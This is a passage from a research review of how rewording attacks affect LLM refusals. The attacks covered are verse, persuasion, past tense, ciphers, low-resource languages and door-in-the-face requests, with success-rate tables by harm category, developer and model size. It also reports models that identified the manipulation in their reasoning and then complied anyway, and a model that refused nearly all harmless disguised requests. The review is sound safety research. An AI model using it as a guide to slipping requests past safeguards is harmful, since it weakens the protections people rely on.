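The researchers concluded that the seven cases came from milder vocabulary and had little to do with rhyme. To make the prose rhyme, they had replaced explicit harmful words with milder synonyms. They then tested vocabulary by itself. Moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems changed how the model responded, but swapping in fairly neutral words did not. The test used one model and a small sample, and they give no count for it. The result still agrees with Golchin and Wetter's finding, and unlike their test, this one kept the request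 in the real world.

The researchers also tested whether the model fails to distinguish poetry from prose. They recorded its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word counts when the model generates the next one, over the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply. A simple classifier using these weights could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but could tell safe replies from unsafe ones only about 66% of the time, where guessing would score around 50%. The model clearly processes verse differently, but that difference is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. The high accuracy on verse is not very surprising, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. The low accuracy on safety may partly reflect the method, because attention is only one part of the model and the signs of harm could lie elsewhere.

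The paper's appendix includes a small test of 20 pairs of poems and prose prompts covering the same four areas of risk as the original handwritten poems. Qwen3-14B gave seven unsafe replies to the poems and six to the prose. A test with so few pairs and only one model can't overturn the paper's findings, but it shows why the missing prose versions of the handwritten poems matter. Without them, a high rate of unsafe replies to a set of poems may be due more to the requests than to the verse.

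The same lab also tested other literary forms. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid requests in 40 short stories that the models had to analyse, and 71.3% of the attempts succeeded across 26 models. A larger benchmark followed in April 2026. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five literary or scholarly styles and tried them on 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Success rates ranged from 37% to 65% across the five styles, and from 9% to 81% across the models.

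These later studies cover newer models, but they test more than style. Each of the five styles comes with a demanding task that looks legitimate, such as interpreting a difficult text. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the task adds competing objectives to the mismatched generalization that comes from the unfamiliar style. The judges also saw the reply without the request and were told to mark doubtful replies as unsafe. This probably inflates the 55%, although the same rule produced less than 4% for the direct requests.

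### Persuasion

Another kind of rewording leaves the question itself unchanged and adds social pressure. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere, tested this in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), using seven principles from the psychology of influence, such as deference to authority and loyalty to one's own group. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances.

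This is the best controlled of the studies. The researchers paired each persuasive prompt with an unpersuasive one of similar length, tone and context, and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Commitment was the most effective principle, but it is closer to multi-turn persuasion than to rewording because the user first asks for something easier.

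The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because persuasion could not show much effect on a request that a model always answers or always refuses. The 35.3% rate and the 16-point increase are therefore estimates for borderline requests, not for harmful requests in general. The increase is also much smaller than in the team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), where persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to that study's older, non-reasoning model and its easier request, which was to insult the user.

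The control prompts asked the same three models about the same six substances without any persuasion, yet average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on how the prompt set the scene. Judging by the printed example, the control for commitment was simply the plain question, which got 47% compliance. The prompts that used authority, liking, reciprocity and group loyalty got 26% to 45%, more than their own controls but less than the plain question. Neutral details of the scene evidently mattered at least as much as most of the persuasion, which fits the researchers' warning that their results do not rank the seven principles.

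### Do refusals follow words or intent?

Models seem to respond to several signs together, including a request's words, the form of the question, the genre and the apparent situation. Refusals can't depend only on a request's aim, since these changes kept the aim and still made a difference. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the results either, because in 2024 most models answered past-tense questions about hacking that still contained the word "hacking". Alarming words are probably the strongest single sign, judging by the studies by Golchin and Wetter and by Sorokoletova and colleagues, but the two studies have different weaknesses and neither isolates the effect well enough to measure it.

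Some models held up well against restyled requests, but they may have been wary of odd input rather than aware of the intent. In the study of stories, models that refused usually declined the whole task in general terms and rarely pointed out the harmful content. Claude Haiku 4.5's result on the poems is ambiguous in the same way. If it had recognised harmful aims equally well in both forms, attacks would have succeeded about as often in verse as in prose, but they succeeded less often in verse.

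Testing a model on harmless poems would help show why it refuses harmful ones. If it answers the harmless poems, it is probably responding to the content, and if it refuses them too, it is responding to the verse. The poetry study used only harmful prompts. Of the three main studies, only the one on tense measured over-refusal, and it found that the easiest way to reduce the attack's success rate to 0% produced a model that also refused many legitimate requests.

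A very low success rate for direct requests in a developer's safety figures is weak evidence that the model will refuse reworded ones. The models in the April 2026 benchmark answered fewer than one in 25 direct requests but more than half of the rewritten ones. None of these studies covers models released since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, but they cover only that subject and do not report results for reworded requests separately.

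## Do encodings, ciphers and rarely used languages still work?

Public tests suggest that leading commercial models now resist most of the disguises that worked on GPT-4 in 2023, though some still work. The results are harder to interpret than those for rephrasing, because a low attack success rate may mean either that the model detected the harmful requests or that it couldn't decipher them.

### The early results

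In 2023, the Base64 attack got about a third of Wei and colleagues' requests past GPT-4, and slightly more past Claude v1.3. Later that year, Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) tried it on the June version of GPT-4, and it succeeded for only one of 520 requests. They used a different set of requests, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. They suggested that OpenAI had added protection against the attack.

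The same version of GPT-4 was much weaker against machine translation. Yong and colleagues found that it answered 53% of the requests in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic, but fewer than 1% in English. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are low-resource languages, meaning that little written text in them is available for training. The study's headline figure of 79% counts a request as a success if it got through in any of four such languages. Among the eight more widely used languages they tested, the highest rate was 13%, for Bengali.

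Reported success rates for ciphers were even higher, but they show little about what the encoding itself contributed. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best English encoding drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 72.1% of the time, averaged over 11 subjects, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7% of the time. However, the prompts also contained other material meant to encourage unsafe answers. On questions about crime, a version with no real cipher drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, about as often as the ciphers did.

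The attack in *ArtPrompt* (2024) replaces a sensitive word with the same word drawn in keyboard characters. Models of the time were bad at reading such drawings but could often guess the word from the rest of the sentence. There seems to be little public evidence on how current commercial models handle this attack.

### OpenAI's tests in August 2025

OpenAI's joint exercise with Anthropic better shows how later models handle disguised requests. OpenAI tried encodings, simple ciphers, altered spelling and split-up words, among other techniques, on its own models and on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models' own training.

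Light obfuscation occasionally worked on the two Claude models and translation mostly failed, but they were more vulnerable to requests rephrased in the past tense. The few remaining failures of o3 were mainly on encoded prompts, with some on combined attacks and a small number on translations into low-resource languages. Light obfuscation and encodings worked more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI did not publish a success rate for each technique, so readers cannot tell how often the "scattered" successes occurred. The grader's mistakes on the Claude models make a few isolated successes even harder to interpret. All six models have since been replaced, and newer public results for encodings on commercial models are scarce.

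### Capability helps both sides

A disguise works only if the safeguards miss the request and the model still understands it. Yuan and colleagues checked the second condition by having people read 50 replies for each cipher. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no natural, relevant replies to requests in Morse code or in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 gave such replies to 86% of the requests in Morse code and 94% of those in the shift cipher. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) describes the same pattern with less familiar ciphers, which GPT-3.5 struggled to decode and GPT-4o could read.

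Wei and colleagues expected this to continue. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of their requests in ROT13, another simple letter cipher, and they thought GPT-5 might understand it. They warned that the number of abilities a developer has to defend could grow quickly as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 lost little accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests, most of which used ciphers, which suggests that today's strongest models can read a great deal of disguised text.

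The attack in *ArtPrompt* worked even though models only partly understood the prompt. It relied on them being poor at reading the drawing but good at guessing from context.

But the ability to decode can also help a model refuse. A reasoning model can write out the decoded request before it answers, which gives it the kind of plain request that its refusal training covers. Developers also train some models to reason about their safety rules at this point. A model that starts answering immediately has no chance to check the decoded request first.

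OpenAI's results fit this account. The reasoning models resisted most of the attacks, which worked more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in the same month, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. But the reasoning and non-reasoning models also differed in their training, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

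Reasoning before answering does not guarantee that a model will refuse, either. The benchmark *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tests models on security-related prompts in English and Korean. In some cases, a model behaved more safely with one version of a prompt than with another. In roughly a third of such cases where its reasoning was visible, the model identified the manipulation in its reasoning and then complied anyway. The past-tense attacks on o1 produced the same behaviour in 2024.

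### Has the gap between languages closed?

The safety gap between rarely used and widely used languages has nearly closed, on average, for the leading commercial models, at least in the languages researchers test most. Lee and colleagues ran MultiJail, an older test with the same 315 prompts in ten languages, on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or later. The models gave unsafe replies 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The researchers report that this difference is not statistically significant, which is surprising with 81,900 replies, but it is small either way.

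The average conceals a split between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were all within half a point of equal. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe in the low-resource languages, Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe. (The paper also states that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, which its own figure for Gemini contradicts.)

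Some models now give unsafe replies more often in English than in rarely used languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the same prompts ten times each on models from five developers. Of the 61 configurations they tested, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations. Grok's rate of unsafe replies was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because most models appear four times with different sampling settings. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older research. On a second benchmark, some GPT configurations also did worst in English and some Grok configurations no longer did, so the result depends partly on the prompts.

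Native speakers checked 945 translations of the prompts into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found faults in 11%, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. The GPT-5.2 judge also rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. These faults make the absolute rates unreliable, though they matter less for the large differences between languages on the same model.

In the same study, replies in low-resource languages varied more between attempts, so someone who keeps trying may find a gap that the averages don't show.

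In Korean, which is far from rare, the effect of switching from English depends on the kind of request. With elaborate jailbreak prompts, Lee and colleagues' harm score was on average 10 points out of 100 lower in Korean than in English. With direct requests, the closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the open ones complied more often, by 6 points. The researchers attribute the lower jailbreak scores to translation spoiling some of what made the prompts work, since people had refined them in English against American models. A test that only translates English jailbreaks could therefore make a model look safer in other languages than it is.

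These results don't show whether Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the languages that worked best in 2023, still work, because MultiJail doesn't include them. It does include Bengali, but GPT-4 already refused most of the Bengali requests in Yong and colleagues' test. Most of the evidence on less common languages comes from older or smaller models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in Yoruba than in English.

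Results for the same model can also conflict. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts but gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in five other languages, including Yoruba. In the African-languages study, the same model was 23 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, so it must have failed on at least 23% of the English prompts. This suggests that the two tests' standards were very different.

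Better evidence may be slow to arrive. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about twenty datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages. Safety filters are a separate weak point. Every family of safety classifiers tested in *UbuntuGuard* (2026) scored highest in English, and those scores did not carry over to African languages. Even if a chat model refuses harmful requests equally well in English and Swahili, its filter may miss more of them in Swahili.

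### Failure to understand, mistaken for safety

OpenAI noticed that the Claude 4 models sometimes resisted requests in Guarani, an indigenous language of South America, apparently because they did not understand them. GPT-4 had responded similarly two years earlier. In Yong and colleagues' test, only 16% of the Guarani requests succeeded, far fewer than in Zulu, but GPT-4 refused only 18%. The other 66% received unclear replies. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. This kind of resistance will probably disappear as the model gets better at the language, unless its refusal training improves too.

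The open model Aya 101 looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 out of 1 for comprehension. According to the study, poor comprehension also explains Llama 3.1 8B's apparent advantage in Yoruba. Grok also had a better safety record outside English, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its replies, so poor comprehension does not explain its result.

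A model may also understand a disguised request perfectly well and refuse it only because it looks odd. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by disguising harmless requests as well as harmful ones, using lookalike characters in place of ordinary letters. They sent 100 requests of each kind, on matching themes, to four small open models. These are the shares that each model refused:

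| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones when they were disguised this way. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this and rate all four models as very safe, with Llama slightly ahead. Llama could read the altered letters, since all four models could decode at least 88% of such text. Many of its refusals were caused by the standard instructions that came with the disguised text. It refused 83% of harmless requests sent with those instructions in ordinary letters. Qwen hardly reacted to the instructions, and its extra refusals came from the altered letters.

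Measuring only refusals of harmful requests can also hide progress. Over successive stages of Tülu 3's post-training, its refusals of harmful disguised requests went from 99% to 94%, which on its own looks like no improvement or a slight decline. But its refusals of harmless disguised requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become much better at telling the two apart.

These models are small, and Llama's result changed with a second character set, so the figures can't be applied to commercial models. The same question still arises for commercial models, because OpenAI's published results for o3 and Claude 4 don't include how often those models refused harmless encoded requests. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of their resistance came from recognising the harm.

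Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that refusing every request written in lookalike letters would inconvenience few people. Refusing every request in a particular language would be much harder to defend. In Lee and colleagues' study, models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as often.

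## Which kinds of request are most affected?

Rewording a request makes an unsafe answer more likely in nearly every broad category of harm that researchers have compared. No category is reliably the worst affected, because the order changes with the attack, the models and how researchers measure the change. The most stable result is that requests for sexual content showed the smallest increase in three large tests, though apparently not for the same reason each time.

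### Results by category

In the 2024 past-tense experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got almost every request about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions past most of the models within 20 attempts. They had less success with harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Their 100 requests cover ten categories, with about ten in each, so a single request can change the attack's success rate against a model in one category by about ten points.

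The 20 handwritten poems that Bisconti and colleagues tried on 25 models in 2025 show a similar order. The published rates for the individual poems average 78% for cyberattacks, 53% for weapons of mass destruction and 44% for manipulating people. But each subject has only three to seven poems, and the rates for the weapons poems alone range from 32% to 68%.

Three larger sets of results use the harm categories of AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. Bisconti and colleagues had 100 prompts per category converted into verse. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested 39 open models with known jailbreaks applied to prompts from the benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, did the same with eight open models, 11 attacks and 24 prompts per category. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but they go well beyond rewording, and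 the 2026 set includes role-play and encodings. The table gives the share of unsafe replies before and after each change.

| Category | Bisconti and colleagues: prose → verse | Goel and colleagues: direct → attacked | Maple and colleagues: direct → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.07% → 52.78% | 14.85% → 36.19% | 17.71% → 20.60% |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.75% → 50.10% | 17.74% → 40.01% | 8.85% → 20.45% |
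| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.81% → 45.13% | 20.10% → 43.62% | 3.65% → 17.85% |
| Violent crimes | 9.01% → 46.61% | 24.82% → 44.15% | 1.56% → 16.67% |
| Intellectual property | 7.91% → 44.15% | 11.87% → 34.13% | 14.06% → 22.66% |
| Defamation | 12.36% → 48.41% | 18.23% → 41.50% | 11.46% → 19.74% |
| Specialized advice | 5.13% → 40.43% | 15.10% → 35.42% | not tested |
| Sex-related crimes | 5.15% → 40.06% | 18.08% → 38.07% | 7.29% → 16.87% |
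| Hate | 5.36% → 39.66% | 11.10% → 36.81% | 17.71% → 21.79% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 6.27% → 36.98% | 22.67% → 40.85% | 5.21% → 14.78% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.34% → 36.83% | 26.08% → 41.33% | 14.06% → 16.05% |
| Sexual content | 11.90% → 36.54% | 40.72% → 47.13% | 20.31% → 17.67% |

The 2026 column covers the newest models, but its category pattern comes mostly from the small ones and is weak evidence about the strongest. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose by 7.57 points. The three small models averaged a rise of about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. MLCommons has not published category results for each model because it cannot yet give them reliable margins of error.

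### Points, multiples and starting rates

In percentage points, verse raised the rate most for privacy requests, by 44.71 points, to about six and a half times its starting level. The largest relative increase was for specialized advice, meaning financial, legal, medical or electoral guidance, where the rate rose almost eightfold, from 5.13% to 40.43%.

The rise in percentage points is the number of extra unsafe answers per hundred requests. The multiple shows how much a test of direct requests would understate the risk, but it is unreliable when the starting rate is very low. In the 2026 results, the rate of unsafe answers to requests about violent crimes rose more than tenfold, from 1.56% to 16.67%. The starting rate was based on only three unsafe replies out of 192 (24 prompts across eight models), and three more would have halved the multiple.

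Specialized advice is also a milder category than most of the others. Under the MLCommons standard, a model may answer such questions in full if it adds a disclaimer. Maple and colleagues left the category out because someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. Bisconti and colleagues' judges followed different rules, so missing disclaimers may not explain the eightfold increase. Even so, the increase is less worrying than the same increase for weapons would be.

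Sexual content has the smallest rise in every column, by either measure. In the 2025 MLCommons results, the rate of unsafe replies rose by only 6.41 points, from 40.72% to 47.13%, which was still the highest rate of any category under attack. The rise was small partly because the open models started with such a high rate, but the attacks also turned a net of only about 11% of the originally safe replies on sexual content into unsafe ones, compared with 25% across all categories. In verse, the rate rose from 11.90% to 36.54%, the lowest final rate of the twelve categories. The models in the poetry study therefore resisted these requests better than others, while the models in the MLCommons test were bad at refusing them in any form.

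Maple and colleagues attribute most of the differences between categories to the starting rates. Unsafe response rates ranged from 1.56% to 20.31% before the attacks and from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack. They rose most in the categories that models had refused most reliably, because more of those requests had been refused to begin with. This explains why violent crimes and weapons top the 2026 ranking, with no need to assume anything special about either subject.

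In the poetry study, the starting rates were all fairly close together and did not predict how much each rose when requests were put into verse. Defamation had the highest starting rate and an above-average rise, while child sexual exploitation had a fairly low starting rate and one of the smallest rises.

### How real are the differences?

In the 2026 test, the type of attack mattered more than the subject of the request. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, while encodings and several other types drew them only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. That gap of more than 20 points is far larger than the eight-point spread between subjects under attack. A benchmark with a different mix of attacks could easily rank the subjects differently.

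Judging errors may add to the differences between categories. On a set of replies labelled by people, Maple and colleagues' automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons gives rates of 17.1% and 29.7% for its 2025 version. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies would report an unsafe rate at least that high, and the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than most, so the size of the error in each category is unknown.

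The judge counts a reply as unsafe if it gives usable help or, in most categories, if it only treats the harmful act as acceptable. The published rates combine the two, so the 16.67% for violent crimes may include replies that contained no instructions.

Another 2026 test, *Same Model, Different Weakness*, covered leading models that accept images as well as text and found no clear differences between subjects. The odds of a successful attack were about a quarter lower for illegal activities than for disinformation, the reverse of what the past-tense results would suggest. However, the 95% credible interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.44 to 1.16, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The other comparisons between subjects were just as inconclusive.

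### Telltale words, general knowledge and dual use

Past-tense rephrasing works less well on subjects such as sexual content, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to telltale words in the requests. Golchin and Wetter's tests suggest that such words probably do affect refusals in general. But they don't explain the differences between categories very well, since past-tense questions containing the word "hacking" still worked. Poems also tend to use milder words than the prose they are based on, so if blunt words were causing the refusals of sexual content, it should be among the subjects most affected by verse, but it was the least affected.

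Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noticed that their attack worked well when an answer needed only general knowledge, but poorly on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event. This may be because a past-tense question is about how people did something. An explanation of how people carried out fraud or hacking can itself be the harmful answer, but the harm in harassment or disinformation usually lies in a finished text, which an explanation doesn't provide. Consistent with this, some of the o1 models' replies gave generic information on how to write an article when the original request was for the article itself.

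If finished texts were harder to obtain by any rewording, the categories that consist of them should also have risen less in verse. Verse is a useful test because each converted poem was meant to keep the original task and end with a clear instruction. MLCommons treats five categories as harmful because of the content itself: hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content. These rose by an average of 35.2 points in verse, compared with 35.0 for the other seven. The weaker past-tense results for harassment and disinformation therefore probably have more to do with turning orders into questions than with the subjects. The check is rough, since neither subject has its own category in AILuminate.

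Wording might matter especially for requests about subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses. Many people ask about hacking, fraud or personal data to protect themselves. Refusing all such requests would make a model of little use to them, so the model has to judge each request by its wording. The past-tense results for hacking and fraud fit this explanation, as do the results for verse, where privacy and non-violent crimes rose most. The 2026 MLCommons results fit it badly, with privacy up by only 2.89 points and violent crimes by 15.11. But they are weak evidence against it, because most of those attacks were not rewordings and three small models produced nearly all of the rise.

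### Does each kind of harm have its own refusal mechanism?

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that different refusal mechanisms may protect different categories of request, and that those for privacy and cyberattacks are easier to get around with verse. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that verse affects general safety behaviour and does not exploit a weakness in any one mechanism. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded only the models' replies.

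Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied the internal representations of three small open models across 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, criminal requests and questions that were merely incomplete. For each kind, they subtracted the model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of requests it should decline, and called the result a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the representations while the model runs increases refusals, and removing it reduces them.

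The 11 directions were clearly different from one another, but these differences don't establish separate mechanisms, because adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. Which direction was added mostly changed the style of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing the direction for general safety refusals also largely stopped the model from refusing hate speech and criminal requests, but it still refused many incomplete or impossible requests.

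In the models Joad and colleagues studied, refusal seems to work in much the same way for different kinds of harm. The largest of these models has nine billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be organised differently. Joad and colleagues also changed internal states directly instead of rewording requests. Developers can train a model more heavily on some harms than on others without creating a separate mechanism for each.

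### The subject, or what the answer hands over?

Two requests about fraud can have little in common except their subject. One user may ask how a certain swindle works, while another may ask for a message ready to send to a victim. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) separates the subject of a request from what a fully cooperative answer would give the user.

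In August 2026, Jordan tried the door-in-the-face sales technique on nine commercial models. A person using it asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. The smaller requests were 60 mildly contentious questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The larger request was for a complete ranking, presented as objective fact, and an insult to anyone who disagreed.

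The effect of first refusing a larger request differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request. Three other Claude models also answered more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered less often. All nine models answered more questions after refusing a request on the same subject than after refusing one on an unrelated subject, so the retreat to a smaller request itself made answers more likely, even where the overall effect was negative.

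The technique did not work on requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. No model answered significantly more of them than when asked directly, and Opus 5's answer rate was 13.3 points lower. Jordan's explanation is that most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, while the 60 questions asked only for an opinion.

Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. Jordan calculates that they would have done this for about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference. Since the subject stayed the same, it evidently had not caused the refusals on its own.

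Jordan chose only borderline requests, which the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, and left out the most harmful group. A model might still refuse to explain some aspects of biological weapons. The experiment also didn't test rewording each request while still asking for usable material, so the new wording alone may have removed some refusals. The rewriting was not a jailbreak, because the new requests asked for less and the models had good reason to answer them.

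The result weakens comparisons between subjects. If most prompts in one category ask for explanations and most in another ask for finished material, their rates will differ even when a model treats the two subjects alike. None of the three sets of results in the table separates these kinds of request, so some of the differences attributed to subject may come from how people wrote the prompts.

### Where product filters change the picture

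The figures for weapons are probably the worst guide to how finished products behave. Developers of leading commercial models add filters for biological and chemical weapons, and both MLCommons tests used open models without them. Maple and colleagues expect complete systems with safeguards to resist attacks better than bare models. Bisconti and colleagues included commercial models in their tests, but they also did not assess the filters a product may add.

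In a product, then, rewording may affect weapons requests much less than privacy or fraud requests, where protection probably depends more on the model's own training. Google's permanent child-safety protections may already have lowered the attack success rate for child sexual exploitation on the three Gemini models in the poetry study. However, filters can still miss reworded requests, since most past-tense requests got past the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models.

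The research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For harms this serious, that cost is more informative than an average success rate, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The leaderboard covers only these kinds of misuse, not how well the same products protect privacy or prevent fraud.

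## How much do developers differ?

In the 2025 poetry study, the attack success rate depended much more on the model's developer than on the subject of the request. The rate for verse ranged from 37% to 53% across the twelve categories of harm, but from 5% to 72% across the nine developers. Bisconti and colleagues tested all 25 models with the same prompts and judges, so their figures allow a fairer comparison between companies than the companies' own safety reports do.

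| Developer | Models tested | Prose | Verse | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.76 |
| Google | 3 | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2 | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.87 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.15 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.19 |
| xAI | 2 | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 |
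| Anthropic | 3 | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 |

Outside the top two, a company's result in prose poorly predicted its result in verse. Google and Meta were about half a point apart in prose but 19 points apart in verse. Qwen and Moonshot looked roughly twice as safe as xAI in prose but did much worse than xAI in verse.

The order of the top two developers depends on which models are included. OpenAI's five include gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and run. Its three GPT-5 models alone average 3.78% in verse, below Anthropic's 5.24%. With only three models from each developer, a gap of about 1.5 points is very weak evidence of a real difference.

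The gap is larger on the 20 handwritten poems. In the paper's text, the Claude family's rate of unsafe replies is 45–55%, but in the table it is 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 55% may come from a misread column, since it matches Sonnet's rate of safe replies. According to the table, the Claude models gave 18 unsafe replies out of 60 and the GPT-5 models gave three. It is unclear why Claude did so much worse on these poems than on the converted prompts, since the two sets contain different requests.

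### Company, open weights and size

Company accounts for about 95% of the variance in the 25 models' rates for verse. Nine random groups of the same sizes would account for about a third on average. Google's three models fall within two points of one another, and xAI's two within about one. The exceptions are Moonshot, whose two models differ by 26 points, and OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 nano differ by 22.

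In Bisconti and colleagues' table, the 13 closed models gave unsafe replies to 49% of the handwritten poems on average, and the 12 open models to 76%. Nearly all of this gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those two companies, the averages are 76% for closed models and 80% for open ones, and on the converted prompts they are 57% and 62%. The researchers are therefore right that the company matters more than whether it releases the weights, but their statement that closed models had no systematic advantage misdescribes the averages.

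The larger gpt-oss model gave unsafe replies to 8.94% of the converted prompts, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.69%. A company can evidently train an open model to resist this attack about as well as a good closed one, although anyone who downloads the model can also train the refusals away.

The evidence on size is much weaker than the paper suggests. It states that smaller models consistently refused more often than larger ones from the same provider, giving GPT-5 as the example and mentioning similar trends for Claude and Grok. These are the results for the eight families in which the models' names or published sizes give a rough order, with the largest first:

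| Family | Handwritten poems | Converted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini, nano | 10%, 5%, 0% | 6.14%, 3.73%, 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 100%, 90%, 75% | 66.73%, 65.79%, 64.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 35%, 45%, 10% | 5.45%, 9.69%, 0.60% |
| Mistral Large, Small | 85%, 80% | 69.42%, 65.46% |
| Qwen3 Max, 32B | 90%, 70% | 55.44%, 69.05% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Scout | 70%, 70% | 43.44%, 49.61% |
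| Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 35%, 45% | 34.40%, 35.58% |
| gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 50%, 65% | 8.94%, 23.26% |

On the converted prompts, the smallest model did best in four families and worst in the other four, though several of the gaps are tiny. Results on the handwritten poems favour the smaller models somewhat more, but each poem changes a model's score by five points. The paper cites Grok as evidence that smaller models do better, but Grok's results show the opposite on both sets.

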